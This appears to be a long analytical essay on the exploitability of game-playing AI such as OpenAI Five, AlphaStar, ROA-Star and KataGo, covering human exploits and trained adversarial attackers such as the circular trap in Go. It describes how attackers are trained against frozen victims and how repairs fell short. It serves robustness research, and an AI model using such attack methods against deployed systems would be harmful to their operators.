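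Each professional played ten games in one session and ten more a week later. They had three minutes between games and a longer break after every five, and could use the breaks to watch replays and plan. They could choose a flat fee of 100 yuan per game, or 150 for a win and 50 for a loss. Jieshi and MacSed chose to be paid by results, while Cyan took the flat fee. Afterwards herO, then ranked second in the world among Protoss players, played two best-of-three matches:

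| Opponent | World rank among Protoss players | ROA-Star's wins | ROA-Star's losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jieshi | 19 | 10 | 10 |
| Cyan | 25 | 12 | 8 |
| MacSed | 39 | 10 | 10 |
| herO | 2 | 3 | 2 |

ROA-Star took an early lead against all three of the players in the long series, and its win rate then fell as they learned more about it. Huang and colleagues report that it won a best-of-five against each of them. If those were the opening games, it won at least three of the first five, and so at most seven of the remaining 15 against Jieshi and MacSed. herO also improved, losing his first match 2–0 and winning the second 2–1.

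One would expect this decline when people who can learn play against a frozen policy. But it was fairly small, and nobody had a streak like the team that beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row. Huang and colleagues conclude that the players did not find a strategy that could keep beating ROA-Star. The results are good evidence against an easy exploit, because a professional who had found one in the first session would probably have won most of the second. They are weaker evidence against an exploit that takes longer to find, because a player who discovered a perfect one after 15 games would have gained only five wins from it.

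One of the professionals tried a cannon rush, the early attack that had beaten AlphaStar several times on the ladder. Huang and colleagues published a video in which ROA-Star scouts the cannons and responds in time. They had rewarded their agents for scouting, so better training may have fixed this weakness. But one game is not enough to judge how reliably ROA-Star defended against the rush.

ROA-Star was probably at least close to AlphaStar's level in this one match-up. AlphaStar won five of its six games against MaNa, but with early versions that were faster than the one on the ladder. ROA-Star averaged fewer than 240 actions per minute, with peaks of up to 800, so speed may have helped it too in important battles. Its 35 wins in 65 games put it among the top professionals, not above them, although Huang and colleagues call it superhuman. AlphaStar also played all three races on several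 maps, which ROA-Star never attempted.

The same researchers trained a copy of AlphaStar for ten days to compare the two methods. They then played its main agent against every agent that either league had produced by that point, and did the same with a ten-day version of ROA-Star:

| Main agent after ten days | Average win rate | Win rate against its worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of AlphaStar | 70% | 1% |
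| ROA-Star | 84% | 44% |

The copy lost 99% of its games against at least one opponent, so its exploitability was at least 0.49. ROA-Star's exploitability was at least 0.06, but that low figure covers only the opponents in these two leagues. The copy's results also don't carry over to AlphaStar itself, because ten days at Tencent's training speed amount to about a twentieth of the steps that AlphaStar's main agents took.

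Han and colleagues instead let the exploiters in their Zerg league continue training for longer. Unlike AlphaStar's main exploiters, these remained competitive with the main agent throughout.

### Street Fighter and Pokémon

League training has also failed to prevent exploits in a much simpler real-time game. Li, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *FightLadder*, compared several training methods in Street Fighter II, a game in which two characters fight hand to hand. The agents saw only the screen and learned without human games. The researchers froze the best agent from each method and trained a separate exploiter to beat it. Each pair of figures below is for an agent playing on the left and one playing on the right:

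| Training method | Elo rating | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents learning against each other | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| Policy-space response oracles | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| League training | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |
| Hardest built-in opponent | 1,395 / 1,541 | – |

Policy-space response oracles, like league training, repeatedly add new agents that have learned to beat a mixture of the existing ones. Both methods produced much stronger agents than letting two agents learn against each other. On the left side, league training gained 600 Elo points, enough to win about 97% of games against the weaker agent. But exploiters beat both agents almost equally often. So an agent can become much stronger against ordinary opponents while remaining nearly as easy for a dedicated attacker to beat. *Reinforcement Learning*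 (2026) repeats the 94% figure for league training.

Li and colleagues found that people could also beat these agents rather consistently by crouching defensively and using low kicks at the right moments, even though the agents had learned some sensible habits, such as defending when a human attacked. The paper gives no win rate for this tactic and does not describe how good the players were.

The agents were also far from AlphaStar's level. The built-in opponent beat most of them, and Li and colleagues did not consider any of them advanced players, so some of the exploiters' success may reflect the agents' general weakness. The low kicks are better evidence of an exploit, because such a simple plan kept working. Still, a competent human opponent of similar strength would have been a useful check.

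*VGC-Bench* (2025) describes a stronger agent for competitive Pokémon, which is played in turns rather than in real time. The paper's best agent first learned to imitate human games and then trained against its own past versions. It won all five games against an intermediate player, two of five against an advanced player, and some games against an expert who had qualified for the world championships. The players reported that the agent was very strong at first, but that good players could adapt and beat it after enough games in a row.

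Automated exploiters did even better, winning about 100% of their games after three million training steps. They started from the network that had imitated human games, as AlphaStar's main exploiters did. So an exploiter that starts from human play can still find a decisive weakness, at least in a smaller game against a victim that no longer learns.

### Can outsiders test OpenAI Five or AlphaStar?

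Nobody has published an automated attack on OpenAI Five or AlphaStar, because outsiders lack the access needed to train one. Attackers like those Gleave and colleagues trained need millions of steps of play against a fixed copy of the victim, and neither OpenAI nor DeepMind appears to have released its trained networks. OpenAI turned its program off the day after the Arena closed. DeepMind published AlphaStar's ladder replays and a detailed description of its training, so outsiders can study old games or build their own version, as both Tencent teams did. But they can't use the replays to test how AlphaStar would have responded to a different move.

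Computing power would be less of a problem. AlphaStar's main agents each trained for about 190 billion steps. An attack that used 3% of that, the upper limit in the robot contests, would need 5.7 billion steps, or about six days at the speed of Huang and colleagues' system. DeepMind's own main exploiters could train for a similar number of steps in each attempt, although their targets were still learning.

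The robot contests may be a poor guide to how much training an attack on a StarCraft agent would take, because an attacker in those contests could start untrained and still win occasionally by chance. In the full game of StarCraft, an attacker would probably have to imitate human games first, as AlphaStar's exploiters did.

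## What can a win rate say about exploitability?

A high win rate is weak evidence that a program is hard to exploit, because it is an average over the opponents who happened to play, while exploitability depends only on the best possible opponent. Outsiders can no longer play OpenAI Five or AlphaStar, so the old results are most of the available evidence, and people have drawn very different conclusions from them.

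### Averages and worst cases

Suppose three programs each play many games against the same 1,000 opponents:

| Program | Win rate | Best opponent's average score | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats every opponent in 99.4% of games | 99.4% | 0.006 | Unknown, possibly 0 |
| B always beats 994 opponents and always loses to six | 99.4% | 1 | 0.5 |
| C beats every opponent in 60% of games | 60% | 0.4 | Unknown, possibly 0 |

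A and B have the same win rate, but B is as exploitable as a program can be, because anyone who copies one of the six winners will beat it every time. Even C may be less exploitable than B. The exploitability of A and C is unknown, because someone outside the 1,000 might do better against them.

OpenAI Five won 99.4% of its games in the Arena, although Berner and colleagues and the GamesBeat headline both present that figure as a share of players. It was unbeaten against 99.1% of teams. Neither figure gives a useful lower bound on its exploitability, because the average human score of 0.006 is far below the 0.5 that the formula subtracts.

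The ten-win streak gives a lower bound on OpenAI Five's exploitability. If the streak includes every game the team played with its final plan, the team probably had at least a 74% chance of winning each game, which would make exploitability at least 0.24. This estimate is rough because the team may also have lost games that nobody reported.

A win rate also depends on how good the opponents are and which mistakes they make. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward "brittle agents", which exploit flaws specific to those opponents but have serious flaws of their own. It instead calculates the best response exactly, which is practical only in fairly small games. Ratings have the same problem. In *VGC-Bench*, exploiters beat four Pokémon agents about 100% of the time, even though these were the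 highest-rated agents in their categories.

Strong results can hide mistakes even in simple games. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) tested programs on Connect Four and Chomp, a game in which players take turns biting pieces off a grid and try to avoid the poisoned square. Perfect play is known for the versions it used, so the researchers could check the programs' moves against it. Programs with very good results still kept failing to find the sequences of moves that perfect play requires. Nobody knows what perfect play is in Dota 2 or StarCraft II, so researchers can't check programs for those games in the same way.

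### Ten wins in a row

Humans won 0.58% of the Arena's competitive games. If every game had carried that chance, the probability of a team winning ten games in a row would have been

(42 / 7,257)¹⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁻²³

or about 4 in 10²³. The streak could have started at many points during the weekend, but even 7,257 possible starting points raise the chance only to about 3 in 10¹⁹. The team was not merely lucky.

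This calculation rules out the idea that every team had the same small chance, but it doesn't explain why one team's chance was so much higher. Engadget described the team as "presumably fantastic", which attributes the streak to skill. Suppose an exceptionally skilled team and a less skilled team with a good exploit would each win 80% of their games against OpenAI Five. Either team would win ten in a row about 11% of the time, so the streak alone gives no reason to prefer one explanation over the other.

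The evidence for an exploit is how the team played and the fact that four professional teams had failed to win a single game in the preceding months. The five players' results against other human teams would also help. If they were only moderately successful in ordinary games, general skill could not explain the streak. GamesBeat reported an average rating of 6,500 MMR, but that figure covers all the winning players, not just these five.

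### Ninety ladder games

AlphaStar's ladder record raises the opposite problem, since an exploit could exist without ever affecting the results. Suppose one potential opponent in 1,000 knew a way to beat AlphaStar every time. The chance of meeting at least one such player in 90 games against random opponents would be

1 − 0.999⁹⁰ ≈ 0.09

so the test would miss the exploit completely about 91% of the time. The 90 games were also split among three agents, one for each race. A trick that worked against only one of them would have had just 30 games in which to appear:

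| Share of opponents who know the exploit | Chance of meeting one in 30 games | In 90 games | In 3,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 96% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 26% | 60% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 9% | 95% |

Even these figures are optimistic. AlphaStar played anonymously, so an opponent who knew a trick might not have thought to use it. Battle.net also matched AlphaStar with players of similar strength, so a trick known mainly to weaker players would rarely have come up. If an opponent had used such a trick once, it would have added only one loss to the 29, and the win rate would not have shown that this loss was unusual.

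A longer test on a public ladder is better evidence. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on an agent for Generals.io, an online strategy game with hidden information. The agent came first in all ten weekly standings while it was on the ladder and was significantly ahead in its games against each of the two strongest humans. If players had found an easy exploit and shared it, the agent's lead would probably have disappeared. But the ladder had 14,616 players, and one person with a reliable trick could hardly have changed the agent's overall rating. Its results against particular opponents are therefore more informative about exploits than its ranking.

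### Learning between games

People who play the same program repeatedly can learn from each game. In the developers' question-and-answer thread archived by gwern, nadipity listed the humans' advantages as "being able to learn game to game" and knowing that they were playing an AI. OpenAI Five had neither advantage. Farhi said OpenAI had exported a frozen copy a few days earlier and would probably not replace it, because further training had made too little difference to justify the technical risk.

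Suppose a team has a 2% chance in each game of finding a plan that reliably beats a program. The program is frozen, so the plan keeps working. The team's chance of having found such a plan is 4% after two games, 18% after ten and 64% after fifty. The program is equally exploitable throughout, but it will look much harder to exploit in a test where each team plays twice than in one where each team plays fifty times.

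A win rate can mislead even over a long series. A team that loses 40 games while it experiments and then wins ten in a row has a win rate of only 20%, but the last ten games are much better evidence of exploitability than the first 40. However, if the best run is picked out afterwards, a lucky streak can be mistaken for an exploit. A fairer test would have the team announce its plan and then play a new series in which every game counts.

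*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) tests a program for Diplomacy, a seven-player board game. The paper treats performance among human players as the most important measure, but points out that it does not show how they might adapt to the program. If many people copied its style, others would have a reason to look for a counter, and a program that did well at first could start losing. The researchers therefore had experts repeatedly play against six copies of the program, so an expert who noticed a weakness could try to exploit it against every opponent and again in the next game. They also trained an agent to beat the program.

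### What four days can reveal

The Arena allowed repeated play, but only for 78 hours. According to GamesBeat, people played for an average of two and a half hours, and one person played for nearly 30. The average apparently includes cooperative games, since multiplying it by the 39,356 players gives roughly the 10.7 years of total play that GamesBeat reports. Only about 17% of the games were competitive, so most were not attempts to beat OpenAI Five.

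Irpan assumed the test was short because of computing costs, but the developers said it was because Valve kept changing Dota 2. Farhi said OpenAI Five would fall a little further behind with each update unless it trained on the new version. Running the program took much less computing power than training it, since a single game needed only about 16 processor cores. Players could have kept using an old version of Dota 2, but nadipity said this would take maintenance and require them to downgrade their copies. The team hoped Valve would not release an update before the Arena closed.

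Professionals might have found more exploits if they'd had a reason to practise. In a discussion gwern started before the Arena, one commenter argued that professionals were used to the full game and would have to study the 17-hero version separately, which the commenter doubted they would do without a large prize, perhaps $1 million. Irpan was more hopeful. He expected every professional team to try, because a team that could beat OpenAI Five consistently would get valuable publicity, and one that failed could keep quiet. If he was right, professional teams may have lost more Arena games than the press reported.

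A crowd may also miss weaknesses that a dedicated search would find. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compared two estimates of a bot's exploitability, one from its most successful opponent in an existing group of bots and the other from a new opponent trained specifically to beat it. On average, the existing group revealed about 75% as much exploitability as the trained opponents did, and between 50% and 100% for most of the bots tested. Dota is far more complicated than rock-paper-scissors, so the Arena's players could have missed a larger share. But the players, unlike the existing bots, could also invent new plans during the weekend.

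People can easily read too much into a failure to find an exploit. Another commenter in gwern's discussion wrote that finding flaws in the Go program AlphaGo had "proved impossible". Four years later, Wang and colleagues published their attack on KataGo, another superhuman Go program.

### Easy exploits and hard ones

Greg Brockman called the Arena a test of whether OpenAI Five was exploitable "given the entire Internet trying to break it". In his statement to GamesBeat, he said that nobody had found the kind of "easy-to-execute exploits" that work against human-programmed bots. This made him more confident that future AI systems could be made "robust and hard to subvert".

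The record supports Brockman's claim about easy exploits. Most winning players were very good, the first win took over six hours, and only one team had a long streak. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes that team's plan, which required five people to work together across the map. The program could still be highly exploitable, because Brockman's claim concerns the effort needed to beat it. Timbers and colleagues suggest measuring this effort directly by recording how much training an attacker needs.

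However, finding an exploit can take much more effort than reusing it. Once one team has worked out a plan, others can learn it from a recording. The Arena closed after four days, so less skilled teams had little time to copy the ten-win strategy. If a system stayed in use for years, people would have much longer to copy and simplify an attack.

Brockman's comparison with human-programmed bots also leaves out OpenAI's own one-on-one bot, which was a learned program too. Visitors to The International found several exploits in it, including one that needed only two cheap items. Learning alone does not prevent easy exploits, so something else must have made OpenAI Five harder to beat. Longer and more varied training probably helped, as did the difficulty of coordinating five people. The Arena is evidence that one OpenAI program could withstand most human players for a weekend. It is much weaker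 evidence that other systems would hold up, especially against attackers who have more time or can train programs of their own.

Irpan's forecast was more accurate. He expected somebody to find a "cheese strategy", gamers' term for a simple trick that is hard to counter, and noted that people had beaten the one-on-one bot with one. He allowed that OpenAI Five might be too good for this, like the version of AlphaGo that had won 60 online games in a row against professionals, but he expected many more people to try to beat OpenAI Five. The ten-win team confirmed his main prediction, although its strategy was harder to carry out than the word "cheese" suggests. He was less accurate in expecting the number of players to matter more than their skill. His forecast and Brockman's claim about easy exploits can both be right, since a strategy can work reliably and still be hard to find and carry out.

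After OG lost, N0tail said that his team would "for sure" win at least one of five more games, and would win very reliably if it could play 50. To be 95% sure of winning at least one of five games, a team needs about a 45% chance in each. OpenAI announced 2–0 wins over four professional teams, including OG. If each team had a 45% chance in every game, the probability of them losing all eight would be about 1 in 120. OG may have learned enough from the match to do better than the others, but N0tail's first prediction looks optimistic.

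His prediction about 50 games is more plausible because it depends on learning. Irpan thought the important part of N0tail's remark was people's pride in being able to try new things after seeing very few examples. Fifty games is very little practice compared with OpenAI Five's 45,000 years, but a team can use each game to look for a particular weakness. N0tail already suspected a problem with vision, and the ten-win team used invisibility to exploit a closely related one. Repeated play does not guarantee success, though. Three StarCraft professionals each played ROA-Star 20 times without learning to beat it reliably.

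Fifty games would take about 25 hours at the average length of OG's two games, or nearly 38 hours at the usual 45 minutes per game. To play that many in the Arena, a team would have had to play for a third to half of the time the Arena was open. No published account mentions OG playing such a series, so N0tail's prediction remains untested.

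## How closely do these cases resemble the exploits found in Go programs?

The exploits in Go programs, like the clearest human exploits of OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, probably worked because training rarely produced the situations in which the programs failed. But the evidence from Go is much stronger, because researchers could play a frozen program thousands of times, examine its mistakes and try to repair them. The Go exploit is also more extreme, since it lets a weak player beat a program far stronger than any human.

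### The circular trap

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, the leading open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search then explores how the game might continue. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

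After blocking the attack that lured KataGo into passing too early, Wang and colleagues trained a second attacker. It learned only from its own moves in games against frozen versions of KataGo. Like KataGo, it searched ahead before choosing a move, but it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained attacker would have lost almost every game against the full program, so it started against an early version without search and moved on to stronger ones as it improved. Training took 2,223 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), or about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

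The attacker learned to build a small group of stones that KataGo would surround, forming a ring with its own stones. The attacker then surrounded the ring from the outside and captured it, which usually decided the game. KataGo typically predicted a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, and often detected the threat only one move before the capture. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) notes that an amateur can avoid the capture almost every time by capturing the small group inside the ring first.

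With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, but the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. When KataGo used ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker was a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and it ranked at a novice's level on a public server after more than 2,300 games.

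People could also use the trap. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, studied the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* places him one level below the top amateur rank. The team's web page *Human games* lists 14 wins in 15 games against a KataGo-based bot, the strongest then available on the server. In the game he lost, Pelrine captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat the bot after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a top professional beat practically anyone.

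An ordinary win over KataGo looks very different from an exploit. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). Shin had a two-stone handicap and five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Yangcheng Evening News's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) puts the value of the handicap at about 17 points. In the second game, Shin protected this lead with a long opening sequence called the Flying Dagger, which settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. Neither newspaper describes a trap. Shin needed a two-stone handicap to win, whereas an amateur using an exploit could give KataGo nine stones and still beat it.

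### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with circular groups, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the improved program, it won 47% of 400 games with a slightly different circular trap.

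Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and tested two other defences:

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the program's | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
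| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

The first row uses a newer estimate of KataGo's training compute, which is why it gives 10% instead of 14%.

For the nine-round defence, the researchers alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself. It learned to beat each attacker it had practised against when using a modest amount of search, but the final attacker, which it had not practised against, won 42% of games. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them, so many more rounds would have required a lot of computing power.

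The last defence was a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which works outward from patterns of neighbouring points. Its developer had suggested that such a network might learn to judge groups by a local rule that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. The program was about as strong as top professionals or slightly better, depending on the settings, but circular traps still worked against it.

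These defences made attacks harder. One new attacker won 81% of its games against the nine-round version at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The training also exposed a different flaw. At 512 visits, the December 2023 version lost 91% of games to an attacker that got it to give away two stones. KataGo's play relied on recapturing, but a rule against repeating an earlier position made that illegal.

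On his third attempt, Pelrine used a larger ring to beat the December 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits. A more complicated trap took him over 20 attempts, even though KataGo had only 512 visits. The newest KataGo network in these experiments dates from May 2024, and nobody appears to have published a similar attack on a later one.

### Four cases compared

The Go exploit differs from the other cases in how people found it, how often they repeated it and how much they learned about the flaw:

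| | Circular trap in Go | Ten-win Dota strategy | MaNa's win over AlphaStar | AlphaStar's ladder losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who found it? | A trained attacker; people then copied it | A team of five in the Arena | MaNa | Various players, who did not know when they faced AlphaStar |
| Skill needed | Strong amateur | High, with close teamwork | Top professional | Mostly Master or Grandmaster level |
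| How often repeated? | 973 wins in 1,000 games by the attacker; 14 in 15 by Pelrine | Ten wins in a row | Several raids in one game | No known series; various players won seven of nine games with early cannons |
| Was the program superhuman? | Yes, by a wide margin | Probably, at its restricted version of Dota | No, about as good as top professionals | No, in the top 0.15% of ranked players |
| Did it search ahead? | Yes | No | No | No |
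| Has anyone located the flaw? | Partly | No, only the behaviour | No, only the behaviour | No, only some mistakes |
| Did retraining remove it? | It stopped known attacks, but not new ones | Not tested | Not tested; later agents made similar mistakes | Not tested |

### Evidence for a common cause

Circular groups are rare in KataGo's self-play. Copies of OpenAI Five probably rarely split-pushed in training as the ten-win team did, and the agents in AlphaStar's early league may rarely have harassed one another as persistently as MaNa did. All three programs learned to play well in the situations their training opponents usually created, and all three had fixed weights when they lost.

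The Go experiments support this explanation more directly than any published test of OpenAI Five or AlphaStar. Adding a few circular positions to training was enough to stop the original attacker. Similarly, early versions of KataGo misplayed the Flying Dagger, the opening that Shin later used, until the developer added positions from it to the training games. Tseng and colleagues left those positions out when they trained their transformer, which seems to have developed the same weakness. The professional Ryan Li used the opening to beat the program. Li agreed to avoid the opening in their next game, and the program won.

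Circular traps have also worked against other Go programs, including Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt. Since the transformer was vulnerable too, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining explanation. A program that plays only against itself always faces an opponent that is equally strong and evaluates positions the same way, so it can settle on a faulty rule that its opponent never exposes.

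Self-play may not be the whole explanation, though. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on a million human games. Using 24 games from the earlier Go research, they estimated that the circular attack would succeed 70% of the time against an ordinary convolutional network and 24% against one that also had transformer layers. So both networks were vulnerable even though they had learned from human games. AlphaStar also started from human games, and MaNa's raids still worked against it. Human games can leave gaps in training too, so lack of practice describes the common cause better than self-play alone.

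The nine-round defence also resembles AlphaStar's later league. KataGo learned to beat known attackers but lost to new variations of the same trap, much as AlphaStar stopped a basic cannon rush but lost to a slightly different one. The Go result makes it more plausible that the league only partly corrected some weaknesses. Wang and colleagues suggested that a league like AlphaStar's might be more robust than self-play, but AlphaStar's ladder losses are a reason to be cautious about that suggestion.

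As in Go, people could easily have avoided some of the mistakes. Tseng and colleagues call a program "human-robust" if letting an ordinarily skilled person make some of its decisions, without hindsight, would never consistently produce a much better result. An outside observer may choose when the person takes over. KataGo fails this test because a person would capture the group inside the ring. AlphaStar fails it in the game against MaNa because a competent player would leave a few units at home. OpenAI Five probably fails it too, since people would hurry back to protect their Ancient. However, the test excludes some of AlphaStar's ladder losses, because an ordinary player taking over against a better opponent would probably have lost too.

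### Evidence against the likeness

The most important difference is that the Go mistake seems to be very narrow. Tseng and colleagues built a small position in which Black was winning, but their transformer gave White an 80% chance at 512 visits. When they changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate correctly fell to 1.7%. Wang and colleagues compared activity inside KataGo's network for positions with and without a ring, and found clear differences in a few channels of the 26th layer but not in earlier layers. Training on circular positions changed the same channels. This shows roughly where in the network the misjudgement appears, but not how it is produced.

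The ten-win Dota strategy has no comparable explanation. It combined several tactics, each of which might have exposed a separate weakness. If a weakness came from OpenAI Five's scripts, retraining the network might not have fixed it.

But the contrast between a narrow mistake in Go and a broad plan in the other games is partly due to how closely researchers could study each system. Pelrine also needed a plan. He had to build the inside group, get KataGo to surround it, enclose the ring without prompting KataGo to defend it, and hold enough of the remaining board to win. With only recordings of his games, researchers might have described a broad style of play instead of one misjudgement. The Dota strategy could likewise have depended on one or two simple errors that nobody has isolated.

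The mistake with circular groups in Go also covers a very large number of positions. The attackers used rings of different sizes in different parts of the board, with different groups inside them. People can defend against all of these in much the same way, but KataGo's training did not carry over reliably from one to another.

The winner's skill is a firmer difference. A novice could beat the Go attacker, so general skill cannot explain the attacker's wins. Nobody has shown that the team that beat OpenAI Five ten times would lose to ordinary Dota teams, and MaNa was certainly an excellent player, so the evidence that they won through exploits is more indirect.

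KataGo also searched ahead before choosing a move, while OpenAI Five and AlphaStar did not. Wang and colleagues examined five positions in which KataGo had made a mistake with a million visits of search, and it still chose a losing move in all five with a billion. Nobody knows whether even a brief search would have let OpenAI Five foresee the attack on its Ancient, or shown AlphaStar that its army would never catch the warp prism, so their mistakes may have been much easier to correct than KataGo's.

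MaNa's win is the closest match to the Go exploit. AlphaStar repeatedly made one recognisable mistake, and the correct response was simple. The ten-win strategy was more repeatable but harder to trace to a particular mistake. Among the ladder losses, the cannon rushes against the Zerg agent partly resemble the circular trap, but most of the Terran agent's losses do not.

### Do larger and faster games have more exploits?

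Unlike Go, Dota and StarCraft have hidden information and constant action, and they allow more possible strategies. These differences could create more exploits, or they could make exploits harder to find, repeat and explain. The number of reported exploits is not enough to tell which, because it also depends on how hard people looked and what access they had to the systems.

There is some evidence from Go that larger games leave more weaknesses to exploit. The attacker that Wang and colleagues trained set up its trap only on boards of at least 12 by 12 lines. Tseng and colleagues found that two of their attackers needed at least 11 by 11, and another needed 15 by 15. KataGo plays almost perfectly on an 8-by-8 board, so there is little to exploit. However, these minimum sizes may also reflect the space that a circular trap needs and the fact that the attackers had practised mostly on larger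 boards. Even if size matters, Dota does not necessarily have more exploits in proportion to its larger number of possible situations, since many of those situations call for the same response.

Hidden information adds a weakness that Go doesn't have. In Go both players see everything, so a perfect player can always choose the same move in the same position without being exploitable. In StarCraft, a player who always opens the same way may lose to an opponent who expects that opening and can prepare for it without scouting. Such a program can be exploitable even if each of its choices would be reasonable as part of a varied strategy. Unlike in the circular trap, there would be no single bad move to find. AlphaStar's ladder agents were predictable in this way, but their opponents usually had no chance to prepare.

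Still, neither hidden information nor a game's size makes exploits inevitable. Tseng and colleagues point to a method that approximates unexploitable play and works on Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see the identity of enemy pieces. Stratego's tree of possible games is about 10¹⁷⁵ times larger than Go's. They suggest that such methods might find and remove weaknesses like the circular trap, but they did not test this on Go.

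Playing in real time makes search difficult, and the KataGo experiments suggest that even a little search prevents many simple exploits. Without search, KataGo was about as strong as one of Europe's top 100 players, yet a program that placed stones at random near the edge of the board won 45% of its games when KataGo played Black. This trick stopped working well once KataGo searched with four visits per move. Barring early passes also stopped it, so it probably relied on one particular flaw. In ten other positions, KataGo went wrong with 1,600 visits, but with 500,000 it found a winning move in eight of them. By this reasoning, programs without search should have more exploits that people can find easily.

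The history of the discoveries fits that view. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these flaws before their attack. The Arena team that won ten games found its strategy in one weekend. But most people used KataGo to practise or analyse games, while many Arena players were looking for weaknesses.

Real-time play also makes exploits harder to carry out. In Go, Pelrine could place each stone exactly where he wanted, and he still sometimes needed many attempts. If another Dota team copied the ten-win plan and lost, the plan might have been bad, or one player might have reacted half a second too late. A failed attempt in Dota or StarCraft is therefore weaker evidence that an exploit doesn't work than a failed attempt in Go.

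The exact cause of a mistake is also much harder to find in these games than in Go. A Go position fits in one diagram, and a researcher can change a single stone and run the program again. A comparable StarCraft experiment would need a saved game, including everything both players had seen and the contents of AlphaStar's memory. The researcher could then restart MaNa's game just before a raid, change the number of units in the warp prism and see when AlphaStar stopped bringing its whole army home. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for situations in which an agent plays badly, without training an attacker. It is not limited to one type of program, so it might help find such mistakes in complex games, but any such method would still need access to the agent.
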